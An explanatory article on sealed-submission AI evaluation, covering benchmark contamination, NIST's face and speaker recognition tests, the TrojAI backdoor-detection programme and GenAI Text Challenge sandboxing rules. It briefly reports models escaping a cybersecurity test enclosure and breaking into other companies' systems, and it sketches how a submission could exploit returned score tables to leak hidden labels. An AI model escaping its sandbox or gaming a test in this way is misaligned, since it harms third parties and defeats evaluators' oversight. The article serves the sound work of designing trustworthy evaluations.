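# Sealed-submission evaluation of AI models: hidden test data and tests run by the evaluator

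## Why hide the test and seal the model

In a sealed-submission evaluation, a developer hands over a fixed copy of an AI model, and an outside institute tests it on machines the developer does not control, using questions the developer never sees. The *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a new programme of this kind at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. The programme offers developers voluntary testing on "blind data" in a closed-off environment, which lowers the risk that a model was trained on the test data.

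Most published scores are produced under less strict conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and usually the developer runs its own model on a public one and announces the result. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares reading such a result to looking at two exam papers, both marked 92%, where one student reasoned through the questions and the other had the answer key. The reader can't tell from the marks alone which student is which. Judging a model is harder still, because outsiders can rarely see what it was trained on.

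The evaluator therefore wants to keep the questions secret. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks, once public, soon turn up in other repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, which makes them hard to keep out of the next round of training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds that test items also enter training through blog posts that walk through the solutions, and through developers who include them on purpose to climb a leaderboard. Contamination is the usual term for test material, or close copies of it, entering a model's training and inflating its score.

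The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. Weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training sets and the model uses to compute its answers. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the code to run them has the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and add that some developers and governments now treat the theft of weights as a national security issue.

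The public, including hospitals choosing a model and regulators, also wants to know which model a score describes. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the version that does best in an outside test may not be the one that sells best, so a developer may gain by showing one version to the tester and another to its customers. Without a reliable version label, nobody outside the developer would notice the swap.

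These wishes collide. Either the developer sends out its model or the evaluator, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* has it, "risks disclosing 'the test' to the 'tested'". (OpenMined is a non-profit that writes software to get round this dilemma, so it has some interest in stating it sharply. The dilemma is real all the same.)

### What changes hands

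A submission begins with a snapshot, which is a copy of the model's weights and the code needed to run them, as they were at one moment. A snapshot is sealed if the developer cannot change it after handing it in. Developers often package the snapshot in a container, which holds a program and every file and library it depends on, so that the institute can start it without installing anything else or having the developer's engineers operate it.

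The institute can identify which snapshot it received by computing a hash, a short string derived from the contents of a file. Changing even one of the billions of weights changes the hash, but nobody can recover the weights from it. The hash is close to the label Bucknall and colleagues ask for, which would identify a model without revealing anything about it.

A digital signature links a file's fingerprint, or hash, to a signer. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature from the hash, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file.

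Hiding the test and sealing the model do not reveal what the model was trained on. They also do little for a customer who can only use the model over the internet, because checking a hash requires the model file. A published hash can show that the tested model is the one being sold only if someone with access to the weights in commercial use recomputes the hash from them.

The harness is the code around the model that feeds it tasks, manages its tools and the text it works from, and collects its answers. If the developer packs its own harness into the container, the score measures the developer's whole system. If the institute uses one harness for every model, the models are easier to compare, but the harness may suit some of them badly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group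 of ten governments and similar bodies, allows for both choices. It calls for uniform marking in every case but accepts that prompts may have to vary when the aim is to find out the most a model can do.

With access through an API (application programming interface), the tester sends prompts to the developer's servers and gets answers back. The weights stay on those servers, so the developer doesn't have to hand over the model.

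### Four ways to arrange a test

| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Who holds the weights | Who could alter the model during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs a public test | Everyone, the developer included | The developer (or anyone, if it has published them) | The developer |
| The evaluator sends hidden questions to the developer's API | The evaluator, and the developer as each prompt arrives | The developer | The developer |
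| The evaluator runs a submitted model | The evaluator, or whoever owns the data | The developer, with a copy at the evaluator | The evaluator; the developer's part ends at submission |
| Both sides send their assets into a protected machine | The evaluator | The developer, with an encrypted copy inside the machine | Neither side alone, provided the hardware and the software on it hold |

When an evaluator sends hidden questions through an API, the developer's servers have to process them to produce answers. After the first run, the questions' secrecy therefore depends on a promise from the developer. Some developers offer "zero data retention", an undertaking not to keep what customers send. Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether outside evaluators get these terms, or how anyone would verify that a developer kept to them. The score from the first run may well be valid, but the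 next model's score is in doubt because the company training it has had the questions on its servers.

When the evaluator runs a submitted model, the developer's weights are exposed instead of the test data. A developer loses nothing by this if the model has open weights (weights that anyone may download and run), and the evaluator need not ask for them. But the developer of a leading commercial model has a great deal to lose. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that, to protect a benchmark, has been given such weights unencrypted. Developers do submit models to NIST's programme, and NIST's *AITE Overview* lists publication as a condition of taking part. NIST posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the organisation behind it.

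The protected machine is meant to keep the test data hidden from the model's owner and the model hidden from the evaluator. It relies on an enclave, an area of a processor whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's operator cannot read it.

### What exposure does to a score

These precautions are worth taking only if exposure changes scores enough to matter. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to find out how common exposure was, examined 31 models on GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems. Each set has a training part, which developers may reasonably train on if they disclose it, and a test part, which they should not train on.

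The researchers used two measures of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word), so a lower value means better prediction. Accuracy is how often the model, given a problem up to each of five cut points, continues with exactly the right next few tokens. A model might do well on both simply because it is good at mathematics, so the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase every problem three times and recorded how much each measure worsened on the paraphrases. In their example, accuracy on the training part falls from 38.47% on the original wording to 21.52% on the paraphrases, a relative drop of 44%. They then subtracted the drop on the test part from the drop on the training part.

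About half the models appeared to have learned from the training part. Later writers, including Trask and colleagues, have tended to shorten this to "leakage in half of the models", which is easy to misread as half the models having seen the test. Xu and colleagues found weaker evidence that models had learned from the test parts. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, got every sampled continuation right for 25 MATH test problems, compared with 67 from MATH's training part and 223 from GSM8K's.

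But their method could easily miss contamination. The subtraction would come out near zero for a model that had seen both parts, as it would for one that had seen neither. And Aquila2-34B, whose developer had accidentally exposed it to the entire GSM8K test set, did poorly on exact continuation, apparently because its training copy had "The answer is" where the original has a row of symbols. If such a small difference can mislead a later audit, there is a good case for hiding the questions from the start.

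Detection of this sort cannot show how many points a leak adds to a model's score. Measuring that requires leaking a test deliberately, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small language models from scratch, with between 34 million and 344 million weights, on web text mixed with anywhere from 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

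With up to about 10 copies, scores stayed near the baseline, and by about 100 they had reached the ceiling. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The gain came entirely from recall. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to those of uncontaminated models, which at this size are practically zero. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, from 0 to 1 also cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, and those of lightly contaminated ones by a factor of about 2.

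It is unclear how far these results carry over to the models people actually use. A hundred copies of MATH come to some 140 million tokens, about 2% of the training data for the largest model in the study. No commercial developer would get near that share by accident. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that further training on fresh text weakened the effect. Frontier models memorise more readily, but any one test is a far smaller part of their training data, and the researchers caution against applying their thresholds to these models.

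More recent evidence from larger models suggests that dilution does not always stop a model from memorising leaked test items. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked four public base models (models that have had only the first, broad stage of training) for leaks from 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, switched off the signal that normally ends an answer, and let it keep writing. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model then produced the whole item (question, options and reference answer) and no part of it had been in the prompt.

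ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the misspelling "examble". It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average over the 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.17 to 68.55, and it fell from first to last among the four models. Two of the others lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points. The adjusted scores may be too low, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised, or too high, because the probe can miss leaks. But a buyer comparing the four models on their published averages would have picked the one with the most leaked answers.

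Leaving a marking rule out of the prompt does not seem to be enough to keep it out of a model's training. Qin and colleagues tested Kimi-K3.1-Pro as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. One task asks for a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale and mentions no vocal ranges. When prompted to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges that the marking script checks. It may have guessed them, since vocal ranges are textbook material. But across 63 tasks, an automatic judge flagged apparent knowledge of unstated marking rules in 9, compared with 1 for the model's predecessor.

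### What a sealed test can still get wrong

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five kinds by the remedy it survives. A private test set stops only one of them, in which the test items themselves enter the training data. The other four can still affect a secret test. If an institute writes a secret genomics test from case reports published on the web, the model may have read the evidence behind every answer. A question may ask for a forecast of something that happened before training ended. New questions may follow a pattern so common that the model can complete it without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Finally, a model with tools may find the answer during the test, in leftover files or on the web.

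Sealing the model protects against some of these problems in ways that hiding the questions alone does not. If the institute fixed the snapshot before anyone wrote the questions, the model cannot have been trained on them or on the outcome of any later event. An institute that runs the model itself can also cut the network connection and read the logs, though cutting the connection only helps if the isolation holds. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their enclosure and broke into other companies' systems. Freezing the model does not solve the problems of the case reports or the familiar pattern, and a developer who is allowed to submit many variants can still publish the luckiest result.

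Even a perfectly secret test can measure the wrong thing. Such a test lacks construct validity, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines as whether an evaluation measures the concept it claims to measure. For example, a secret multiple-choice medical test may measure textbook recall very well but bedside judgement hardly at all. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading".

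Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking at the questions and objecting to them. The International Network advises evaluators to read through test items by hand where they can, but someone reading a sealed score cannot do so. Faults in the marking are also harder to spot. While preparing their MATH experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues discovered that a widely used public harness gave the benchmark's own reference solutions a score of about 70%, when it should have been 100%. They could catch the error because they had access to the problems, the solutions and the marking code, whereas in a sealed test only the institute can run that check.

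## NIST's face and speaker recognition tests: encrypted software run on private data

NIST has evaluated prototypes of face recognition software since 2000. Developers send in compiled programs, and NIST runs them on photographs that the developers never receive. NIST's *Performance of Automated Face Identification Algorithms* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2017) sets out the rules for the 2018 round, most of which NIST still uses.

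Face recognition software converts a photograph into a template, a block of data that describes the face, and then compares templates. NIST tests two uses of it. In one-to-one matching, or verification, the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many matching, or identification, it searches a gallery of enrolled people for a match to a new photograph, as when police have a picture of a suspect.

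### From agreement to published score

Participation is free, but the developer must first sign NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021). One signatory must have the authority to commit the organisation and one must know the software in detail, though the same person can do both. NIST publishes every result under the organisation's name and accepts no anonymous entrants. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) also ask for an email address at the applicant's own organisation and "a non-trivial web presence" in an earlier guide for developers, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

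The developer then builds its software as a compiled library, a file of machine code that another program can call. NIST takes no source code. The trained model can go in a separate folder of configuration data. NIST publishes a list of C++ functions that every library must supply, and it writes the program that calls them, so every library is run the same way. Such a list is also called an API, but both sides of this one run on NIST's machine, and no data goes to the developer's servers.

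In the one-to-many test, NIST's program passes each enrolled person's photographs to the library, which returns a template in a format private to its developer. NIST joins the templates into one large file, which the library then indexes. The program then passes in new photographs, and the library returns a ranked list of candidates with similarity scores for each. NIST knows who is in each photograph and uses this to score the lists. The library also receives one hint, a label for the kind of photograph (such as a police mugshot or an amateur snapshot), so that developers can adapt their processing to each kind.

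Before submitting a library, the developer runs it through a validation package that NIST publishes and includes the output in the submission. NIST repeats the run on its own machines and compares the results. Grother and colleagues report that the templates and scores are usually identical. A mismatch would mean that the library behaves differently at NIST, perhaps because of a damaged file or a different processor, and NIST would then be scoring behavior the developer had never seen. Passing doesn't show that the library is accurate, because the validation images need not resemble the test images. If validation fails, the developer can send a corrected version or ask NIST to continue with the test anyway.

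After validation, NIST times the library, runs the full test, then writes and publishes the report. If the library crashes or runs too slowly, NIST returns it to its developer. While running, the library may not contact a server or open any outside resource that NIST hasn't specified. It must also give the same output for the same input regardless of what it has processed before, with a few stated exceptions such as indexing the gallery. This rule stops it from learning from the test photographs as it runs. If NIST catches a library trying to make outside contact, it stops all of the developer's tests, deletes the developer's reports and may make the violation public.

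### What the signature and the encryption protect

NIST has developers encrypt and sign their files using the OpenPGP standard, for which free software exists. Anyone can encrypt a file with NIST's public key, but only NIST holds the private key that decrypts it. Developers sign files with their own private keys.

First, each side must confirm that it has the other's real key. The developer generates a key pair, emails the public key to NIST and copies its fingerprint onto the signed agreement. It then downloads NIST's public key and checks its fingerprint against the one printed on the agreement. If the two differ, the developer should contact NIST and not use the key. Without these checks, an outsider could post a false key under NIST's name and read the software of every developer who used it, or could send NIST a poor library in a rival's name.

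Once the developer has signed and encrypted the package, it hardly matters how it is sent. For NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), a test on video footage, developers supplied a download link from an ordinary file host such as Google Drive, which could not open the encrypted file.

NIST says that encryption ensures privacy and signing ensures authenticity, meaning that "the software actually belongs to the submitter". This slightly overstates what signing proves. A valid signature shows that the file was signed with the key named on the agreement, but not who wrote the software. A company could sign a library it had copied from someone else, and the signature would still be valid.

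Encryption protects the software only until NIST decrypts it. NIST's processors need the library and the model in readable form, so anyone with enough access to those machines could copy them. Compiled code is harder to study than source code, but a thief could use the software without studying it. Because NIST has to spread the work over many machines, it also forbids licence checks and limits on the number of runs, so a stolen copy would run for the thief too.

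From this point the developer relies on a contract. In the face recognition agreement, NIST promises to protect a submission at least as carefully as its own confidential information, not to share it with third parties without written permission, and to use it only for the agreed test and for rerunning that test if errors are found. The developer agrees not to file claims over the test against NIST or its sponsors, staff or contractors.

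The signature is still useful after decryption, but mainly to NIST and the developer. NIST can use it to confirm that the library it runs is the one the developer signed. Members of the public have neither the file nor the signature, so they must trust NIST that a published score came from that library. The developer can't recompute the score because it doesn't have the photographs.

### The 2018 one-to-many test

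In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) evaluated 127 algorithms using more than 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. They called it the largest public and independent evaluation of face recognition to that date. They list the entrants as 39 commercial developers and one university in one place, and as 45 developers in another. Most of the photographs were mugshots. Smaller sets came from webcams, photojournalists, amateur photographers and surveillance video.

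To measure progress, NIST repeated a 2013 test exactly, with 1.6 million people in the gallery. The best algorithm of 2013, from the Japanese company NEC, failed to rank the right person first in 4.1% of searches for people in the gallery. The best of June 2018, from Microsoft, failed in 0.23%. At least 28 developers beat the 2013 leader. Grother and colleagues credit the change to convolutional neural networks, which had replaced or joined the older methods. A comparison like this is believable because the data is private. If the 2013 photographs had been public, developers could have trained on them for five years, and nobody could have told how much of the gain came from better software.

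The ranking depended on the measure, so two companies could each correctly claim first place in the same NIST test. Some uses require an algorithm to return nobody when the person isn't in the gallery, so NIST also set a threshold at which only one such search in 1,000 produced a false candidate. At that threshold, with 12 million people enrolled, Microsoft's algorithm missed 15.8% of the people it should have found, while one entered under the name SIAT missed 10.7%. Within a single scenario, error rates ranged from a few tenths of one percent to over fifty percent.

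By 2018, the best algorithms, when allowed to return 50 candidates, missed about as rarely as clerks had mislabelled the photographs, so a recorded miss could easily be a labelling error. Only NIST could check, because the photographs were private. The rules that Grother and colleagues had written the year before required every submitted library to report where the eyes were in each photograph, and NIST planned to inspect the photographs on which libraries disagreed or reported no eyes. This can catch a bad image, but probably not a good image with the wrong name on it.

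### The test in 2026

NIST has since split the programme in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers tests of identity, and a second programme covers other kinds of image analysis, such as estimating age. *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page that NIST has revised since the split, states that the submission procedures have not changed.

The main tests no longer run in phases. In 2018 a developer could enter three algorithms in the first phase and two in each later one. Now it may generally submit one every four months, indefinitely. Grother and colleagues say this limit is meant to save computing time and to slow the rate at which developers can tune their software to the test data. A developer learns a little from each published score about photographs it has never seen. If it keeps the changes that raise the score and drops the others, its software will gradually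 fit those photographs in particular.

Some developers have had plenty of chances. Paravision, an American company, is on its 23rd submission to the one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, an article in the trade press on the results of October and November 2026. At one every four months, 23 submissions take more than seven years. Yet the same results suggest that repetition isn't worth very much. On mugshots four developers shared the best score, wrongly rejecting 0.20% of genuine pairs at a setting that let through one false match in 100,000. Paravision was one of them. Another was TrueSight Laboratories, with the first algorithm it had ever entered. If years of feedback bought a large advantage on these photographs, a newcomer should have struggled to draw level. (It is one newcomer, of course,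 and its engineers may have learned the test at another company.)

TrueSight is also an awkward case for the ban on anonymity. In September 2026 the company was registered in the United States, but Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* found no website for it. Either NIST has relaxed its demand for a web presence or the article missed the site. In any case, the name attached to a score may not tell the public much.

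NIST closed the one-to-many test to submissions on October 30, 2026, and set November 30 for its reopening under new rules, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* reports. A new entrant must first submit an algorithm to the one-to-one test. On a dataset called Visa-Border, the algorithm must wrongly reject no more than 2.5% of genuine pairs at a setting that allows one false match in a million. About seven in ten of the algorithms with a published result at that setting would qualify, and a developer needs only one qualifying algorithm. NIST had required good one-to-one results since 2019 but had not specified a figure. In both tests, every library must also produce a template in under two seconds on one core of a named processor.

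The entry rule saves NIST work, but it also keeps out the weakest newcomers, so the range of one-to-many scores will look narrower than it is across the market. In 2018, buyers could see from the spread of scores that some products on offer were very bad.

NIST is also adding photographs from more kinds of camera, of more varied quality and with longer gaps between pictures of the same person. New photographs probably limit tuning more than the four-month wait does, because what a developer has learned about the old ones helps less with the new ones. But under the policy Grother and colleagues describe, NIST normally runs only each developer's two latest algorithms on new data, so a customer whose system contains an older one may find no score for it on the harder photographs.

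### The speaker recognition agreement

Speaker recognition software judges whether two recordings carry the same person's voice. NIST tests it on sequestered recordings, which the developers never receive. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation* (2024) sets out the terms. NIST plainly adapted this document from the face agreement. Much of the wording is the same, and the signature box still describes the signatory as applying to join the "Face Recognition Vendor Test (SRSE)".

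For the speaker test, NIST wants developers whose systems "can be made available under various terms or licenses" (clause 1.1), whereas the face test is open to researchers and developers generally. The speaker test accepts software that is neither in production nor on sale (clause 2.5), so a prototype is allowed if somebody could in principle license it. Developers submit a container instead of a compiled library (clause 2.2), and should make sure that any datasets of human data, including ones from the internet, have approval or consent for research use (clause 2.4).

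The agreement does not limit the number of submissions. NIST evaluates them in the order they arrive, and one signed form covers all of a developer's later entries. However, clause 5.5 gives any test details on the programme's website priority over the agreement, so NIST can change the rules that developers sign up to, and a limit could still appear there.

Clause 1.2 of the speaker agreement bans anonymous participation in the same words as the face agreement. Under the face agreement NIST "will publish all results obtained", but under the speaker agreement it "may" publish them. Face developers receive their results, while speaker developers receive "some of their results", at the discretion of the evaluation's sponsor (clause 4.2). Withholding results slows developers down in tuning their systems to the test, which is a sensible precaution when there is no stated cap on entries. But readers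 of a published table can't know whether it lists every system NIST tested, because NIST doesn't have to publish every result.

Clauses 5.7 and 5.8 let NIST use the software only for the agreed test and for re-runs that correct errors, unless the developer permits other uses. The test data and the developer's paperwork become the property of the evaluation (clause 5.1), but the software does not.

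A developer may withdraw at any time before NIST receives its submission, and the final report will not mention it (clause 5.6). Neither agreement contains a right to withdraw afterwards. A face developer can't show only its best score, because it has to commit before it knows the score and NIST publishes the failures too, although the main results page lists only each developer's two latest algorithms. In the speaker test, someone other than the developer may still choose which results appear.

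### Prototypes, products and advertisements

NIST tests whatever the developer chooses to send. Grother and colleagues describe all 127 algorithms of 2018 as prototypes from research laboratories, and neither agreement requires a submission to be on sale. Even a company with a finished product has to separate out the core algorithm and wrap it in NIST's functions. It can also send a model that it considers too expensive to ship, provided the model meets the time limits, so the score may be for software that no customer ever runs.

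Grother and colleagues defend the ban on learning from test photographs by pointing out that customers almost always run face recognition software as delivered, without training it on their own data. The tests resemble real use in this respect, but they leave out the customer's camera, lighting and staff, as well as any changes the developer makes between prototype and release.

NIST has tried to give buyers a way to match a commercial product to the algorithm it tested. Each developer in the 2018 test had to include a text file with a version label, which NIST said it would publish so that customers could ask for the "productized" form of what it had tested. The developer writes the label, so buyers have to trust the developer to make it accurate. Grother and colleagues mention that NIST had earlier published hashes of the core libraries for the same purpose. A hash is harder to fake, but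 a hash of the core library doesn't cover the configuration folder, so a developer who kept its trained model there could replace the model without changing the hash. Hashes can also fail to match when the developer is honest, because turning a prototype into a product usually means compiling it again, and the new file will almost certainly have a different hash even if the algorithm is the same.

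A company can also advertise more than its results support. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, announced a case against IntelliVision Technologies, which sells face recognition software. The company had claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias", and the FTC alleged that it had evidence for neither. The complaint drew on NIST's tests, in which IntelliVision's software was not among the top 100 algorithms as of December 19, 2023, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FTC sends a reminder to facial recognition tech companies*. NIST tests many algorithms from the same developers, so ranking outside the top 100 algorithms doesn't necessarily mean ranking outside the top 100 companies, but the result is still very hard to reconcile with the company's accuracy claim.

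The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, plus artificial variants of those images, rather than on the millions of faces it advertised. It further alleged that the company lacked adequate support for its claim that a photograph or video could not fool the system. NIST's recognition scores cannot confirm or refute either allegation, because they measure how well software matches faces, and a sealed test does not reveal the developer's training data. IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's allegations. The January 2025 order bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent testing to support them.

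Nothing in these accounts suggests that IntelliVision sent NIST one version and sold another. The company claimed more than the score NIST had published under its name supported. That score didn't prevent the advertising, but it gave the FTC an independent measurement to check the claims against, which an anonymous test would not have done.

NIST's own answer to all this is that it never vouched for a product. In the 2018 report Grother and colleagues state that naming a commercial product implies no recommendation or endorsement by NIST. A participant who quotes its results, in either test, must add that they "do not constitute an endorsement of any particular system, product, service, or company". The speaker agreement goes further, and clause 5.9 bars participants from using NIST's name in any related advertisement. (How that fits with clause 4.3, which lets them use the results for their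 own purposes and obliges them to print a sentence containing NIST's name, is unclear.)

The disclaimers are fair, since NIST claims only to show how many errors a particular library made on NIST's photographs. Buyers still have to find out whether the product contains that library. Grother and colleagues advise buyers to check whether their installed algorithm is older than the prototypes in the test, and to ask the supplier for the latest version.

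## Offline containers: NIST's TrojAI and GenAI Text tests

NIST requires face recognition software to be submitted as a compiled library, which suits a program that does one narrow job. Research software for newer kinds of AI often depends on dozens of third-party libraries and several large weight files, so NIST takes it as a container instead and runs it on a machine with no network connection. NIST did this for several years in TrojAI, a programme on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models, and has published rules for doing the same in the 2026 GenAI Text Challenge, which covers telling machine-written text from human writing.

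### Detectors on trial

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a model to be set off by a particular trigger. For example, a model that screens network traffic for attacks might work well until the traffic contains a pattern the attacker chose. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019 to find ways to check models that an organisation has bought or downloaded.

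The teams submitted detectors, programs that examine an AI model and estimate the probability that it contains a trojan, so the test items were AI models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 19,264 of these models, about half with trojans. In most rounds NIST published one set of models for training and withheld two others, a test set for the leaderboard and a holdout set for later checks.

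NIST ran the detectors itself instead of sending the test models to the teams and asking for answers. Reese and colleagues explain that researchers who had the models might have solved the problem partly by hand, when the programme wanted an automatic tool. Running the detectors at NIST ensures that a program produced the answers without human help, which matters even if nobody has trained on the test.

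### One run, step by step

A team packs its detector with Singularity, software that puts a whole container into one file and can run it without administrator rights. NIST's *Submission* requires the team to upload this file to Google Drive from a registered account and share it with NIST. The instructions don't include the signing and encryption that NIST requires in the face test. NIST's server checks for new files every few minutes and puts them in a queue. If a team overwrites a queued file, NIST runs the newer version and logs which file it used. The file is therefore sealed when the run starts, which may be some time after the team first submits it.

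NIST then copies the container into a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A container alone shares the core of its host machine's operating system, so a malicious one might be able to interfere with the host. The virtual machine adds a second barrier, which NIST needs because, as Reese and colleagues explain, it does not vet the containers, although every team must name a contact at its institution. The virtual machine has no network access, and the container can read the test data but not change it.

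NIST's program calls the container once for each test model. It supplies the model, some example inputs and an empty scratch folder, and the container writes one number between 0 and 1. NIST deletes the scratch folder when execution ends, which should stop a detector from saving information about one test model to use on another.

The official run stops after 36 hours, according to NIST's *System Architecture*. With 288 test models, that would leave an average of seven and a half minutes for each. If the detector gives no answer for a model, NIST fills in 0.5. Teams can first try their container in a 30-minute run on public data, which is useful because they can't restart it during the official run. NIST also suppresses everything the container prints during the official run, because the team gets the log afterwards and a detector could otherwise print the hidden data into it.

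### Scoring with cross-entropy

The score was at first the average cross-entropy over all the test models:

$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of models, *y* is 1 for a model with a trojan and 0 for a clean one, and *p* is the detector's estimate of the probability that the model has a trojan. Only one of the two terms is non-zero for each model, so each model contributes the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector assigned to the correct answer. Lower scores are better.

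Suppose a detector is tested on two models, the first with a trojan and the second clean, and gives them trojan probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The correct answers therefore got probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the detector scores (0.105 + 0.223) / 2 = 0.164. If it runs out of time before the second model, NIST fills in 0.5 and the score becomes (0.105 + 0.693) / 2 = 0.399. If it answers 0.99 for the clean model, the score is (0.105 + 4.605) / 2 = 2.355, far worse than the 0.693 it would get by answering 0.5 every time.

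Reese and colleagues report that teams soon learned to avoid answers near 0 and 1 and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. NIST eventually switched its main measure to ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen model with a trojan gets a higher number than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, answers of 0.9 and 0.85 would give a cross-entropy of about 1.0, worse than constant guessing, but a perfect ROC-AUC of 1, because the model with the trojan gets the higher number.

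### What teams could learn from their scores

Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, compared with every four months in the face test. Besides the score, NIST sent each team a table showing how many models the detector would have flagged correctly and incorrectly at every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. In principle, this table partly defeats the purpose of suppressing the logs. A detector could compute a hash of each model file and use it to give some models a number that no other model received. The table would then reveal whether each of those models had a trojan, and the team could build the answers into its next submission.

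NIST used a holdout set to check for overfitting to the test set, because answers memorised from the test set are useless on different models. In the first round, containers passed if their cross-entropy was below 0.3465, half the score for constant guessing. Five containers from four teams passed, and NIST ran them again on the holdout. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that three of them, from two teams, stayed below the mark, while the other two scored 0.399 and 0.414. NIST concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted to the test set. This is probably right, but the holdout had only 100 models, and the margin of error on those two scores is about 0.12, so they are compatible with overfitting or with its absence. Some decline in performance is also normal when containers are picked because they did well.

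In a later comparison, Reese and colleagues tracked several teams' detectors from the fourth round and often found better results on the public training models than on the hidden ones, which is ordinary overfitting. But the detectors did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout, so the repeated submissions do not seem to have revealed much about the test set.

Good scores didn't always carry over to other rounds. NIST tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from all three. One team's fourth-round detectors did well on the fourth round but poorly on the second and third. Another team's did well on the fourth and second rounds and passably on the third. NIST's *Results* therefore warns that a leaderboard score applies only to the dataset used and does not indicate a detector's general quality.

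After the first round, NIST announced that it would publish the test and holdout models. Outsiders could then check NIST's labels, which they can't do with the private photographs in the face test. Because the published models would no longer be hidden, NIST needed new ones for the next round.

### The GenAI Text Challenge on paper

The GenAI Text Challenge has three kinds of participant. Given a topic, generators write short narratives that should be hard to tell from human writing. Prompters write the prompts for the generators, some asking for accurate narratives and others for misleading but believable ones. Discriminators estimate the probability that a machine wrote a text and the share of the public that would believe it. Generator and discriminator teams submit containers, while prompter teams submit only a file of prompts.

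NIST had published no results from the 2026 phases by late October. In its February 2026 plan, NIST (2026) scheduled the first phase for July and August and the second for September and October. By June, however, NIST was calling the plan preliminary on the challenge's web page, *GenAI*. It had moved the trial run to September and October and gave no dates for either phase. In late October it was still promising that trial submissions would open soon. The programme's latest published results are from a 2024 pilot, which Iyer, Seo and colleagues reported in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*. The 2026 rules are therefore untested and may change.

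### What each rule prevents

Each team packs its system into a Docker image, the file from which the Docker software starts a container. NIST requires the image to hold everything the system needs, including the weights and any documents it searches. If the system could download its weights during the test, the developer could swap the model after submission by changing a file on its own server.

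NIST starts the container with the network switched off, so the system can't send the test questions to its developer or get help from a person or a larger model elsewhere. The system reads the questions from a read-only folder, so it can't alter them. It can write to only one other folder, so NIST has only one place to check for anything the system leaves behind. NIST's sample command also deletes the container after each run, so the next run starts with a new one.

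Teams must finish all training and tuning before they submit. The test set stays hidden throughout the evaluation, and NIST may never release all of it. NIST will also limit the number of submissions, but will announce the limit only when the evaluation starts. TrojAI's threshold table suggests that both this limit and the information NIST returns with each score matter.

Along with the image, teams submit their build scripts, a list of software dependencies and a description of the system, including its base model and training data. NIST can use these to see how the image was put together and perhaps to rebuild it. They are weaker evidence about the weights, because a build script can copy a finished weights file into the image. NIST then has to trust the team's account of how it trained the model.

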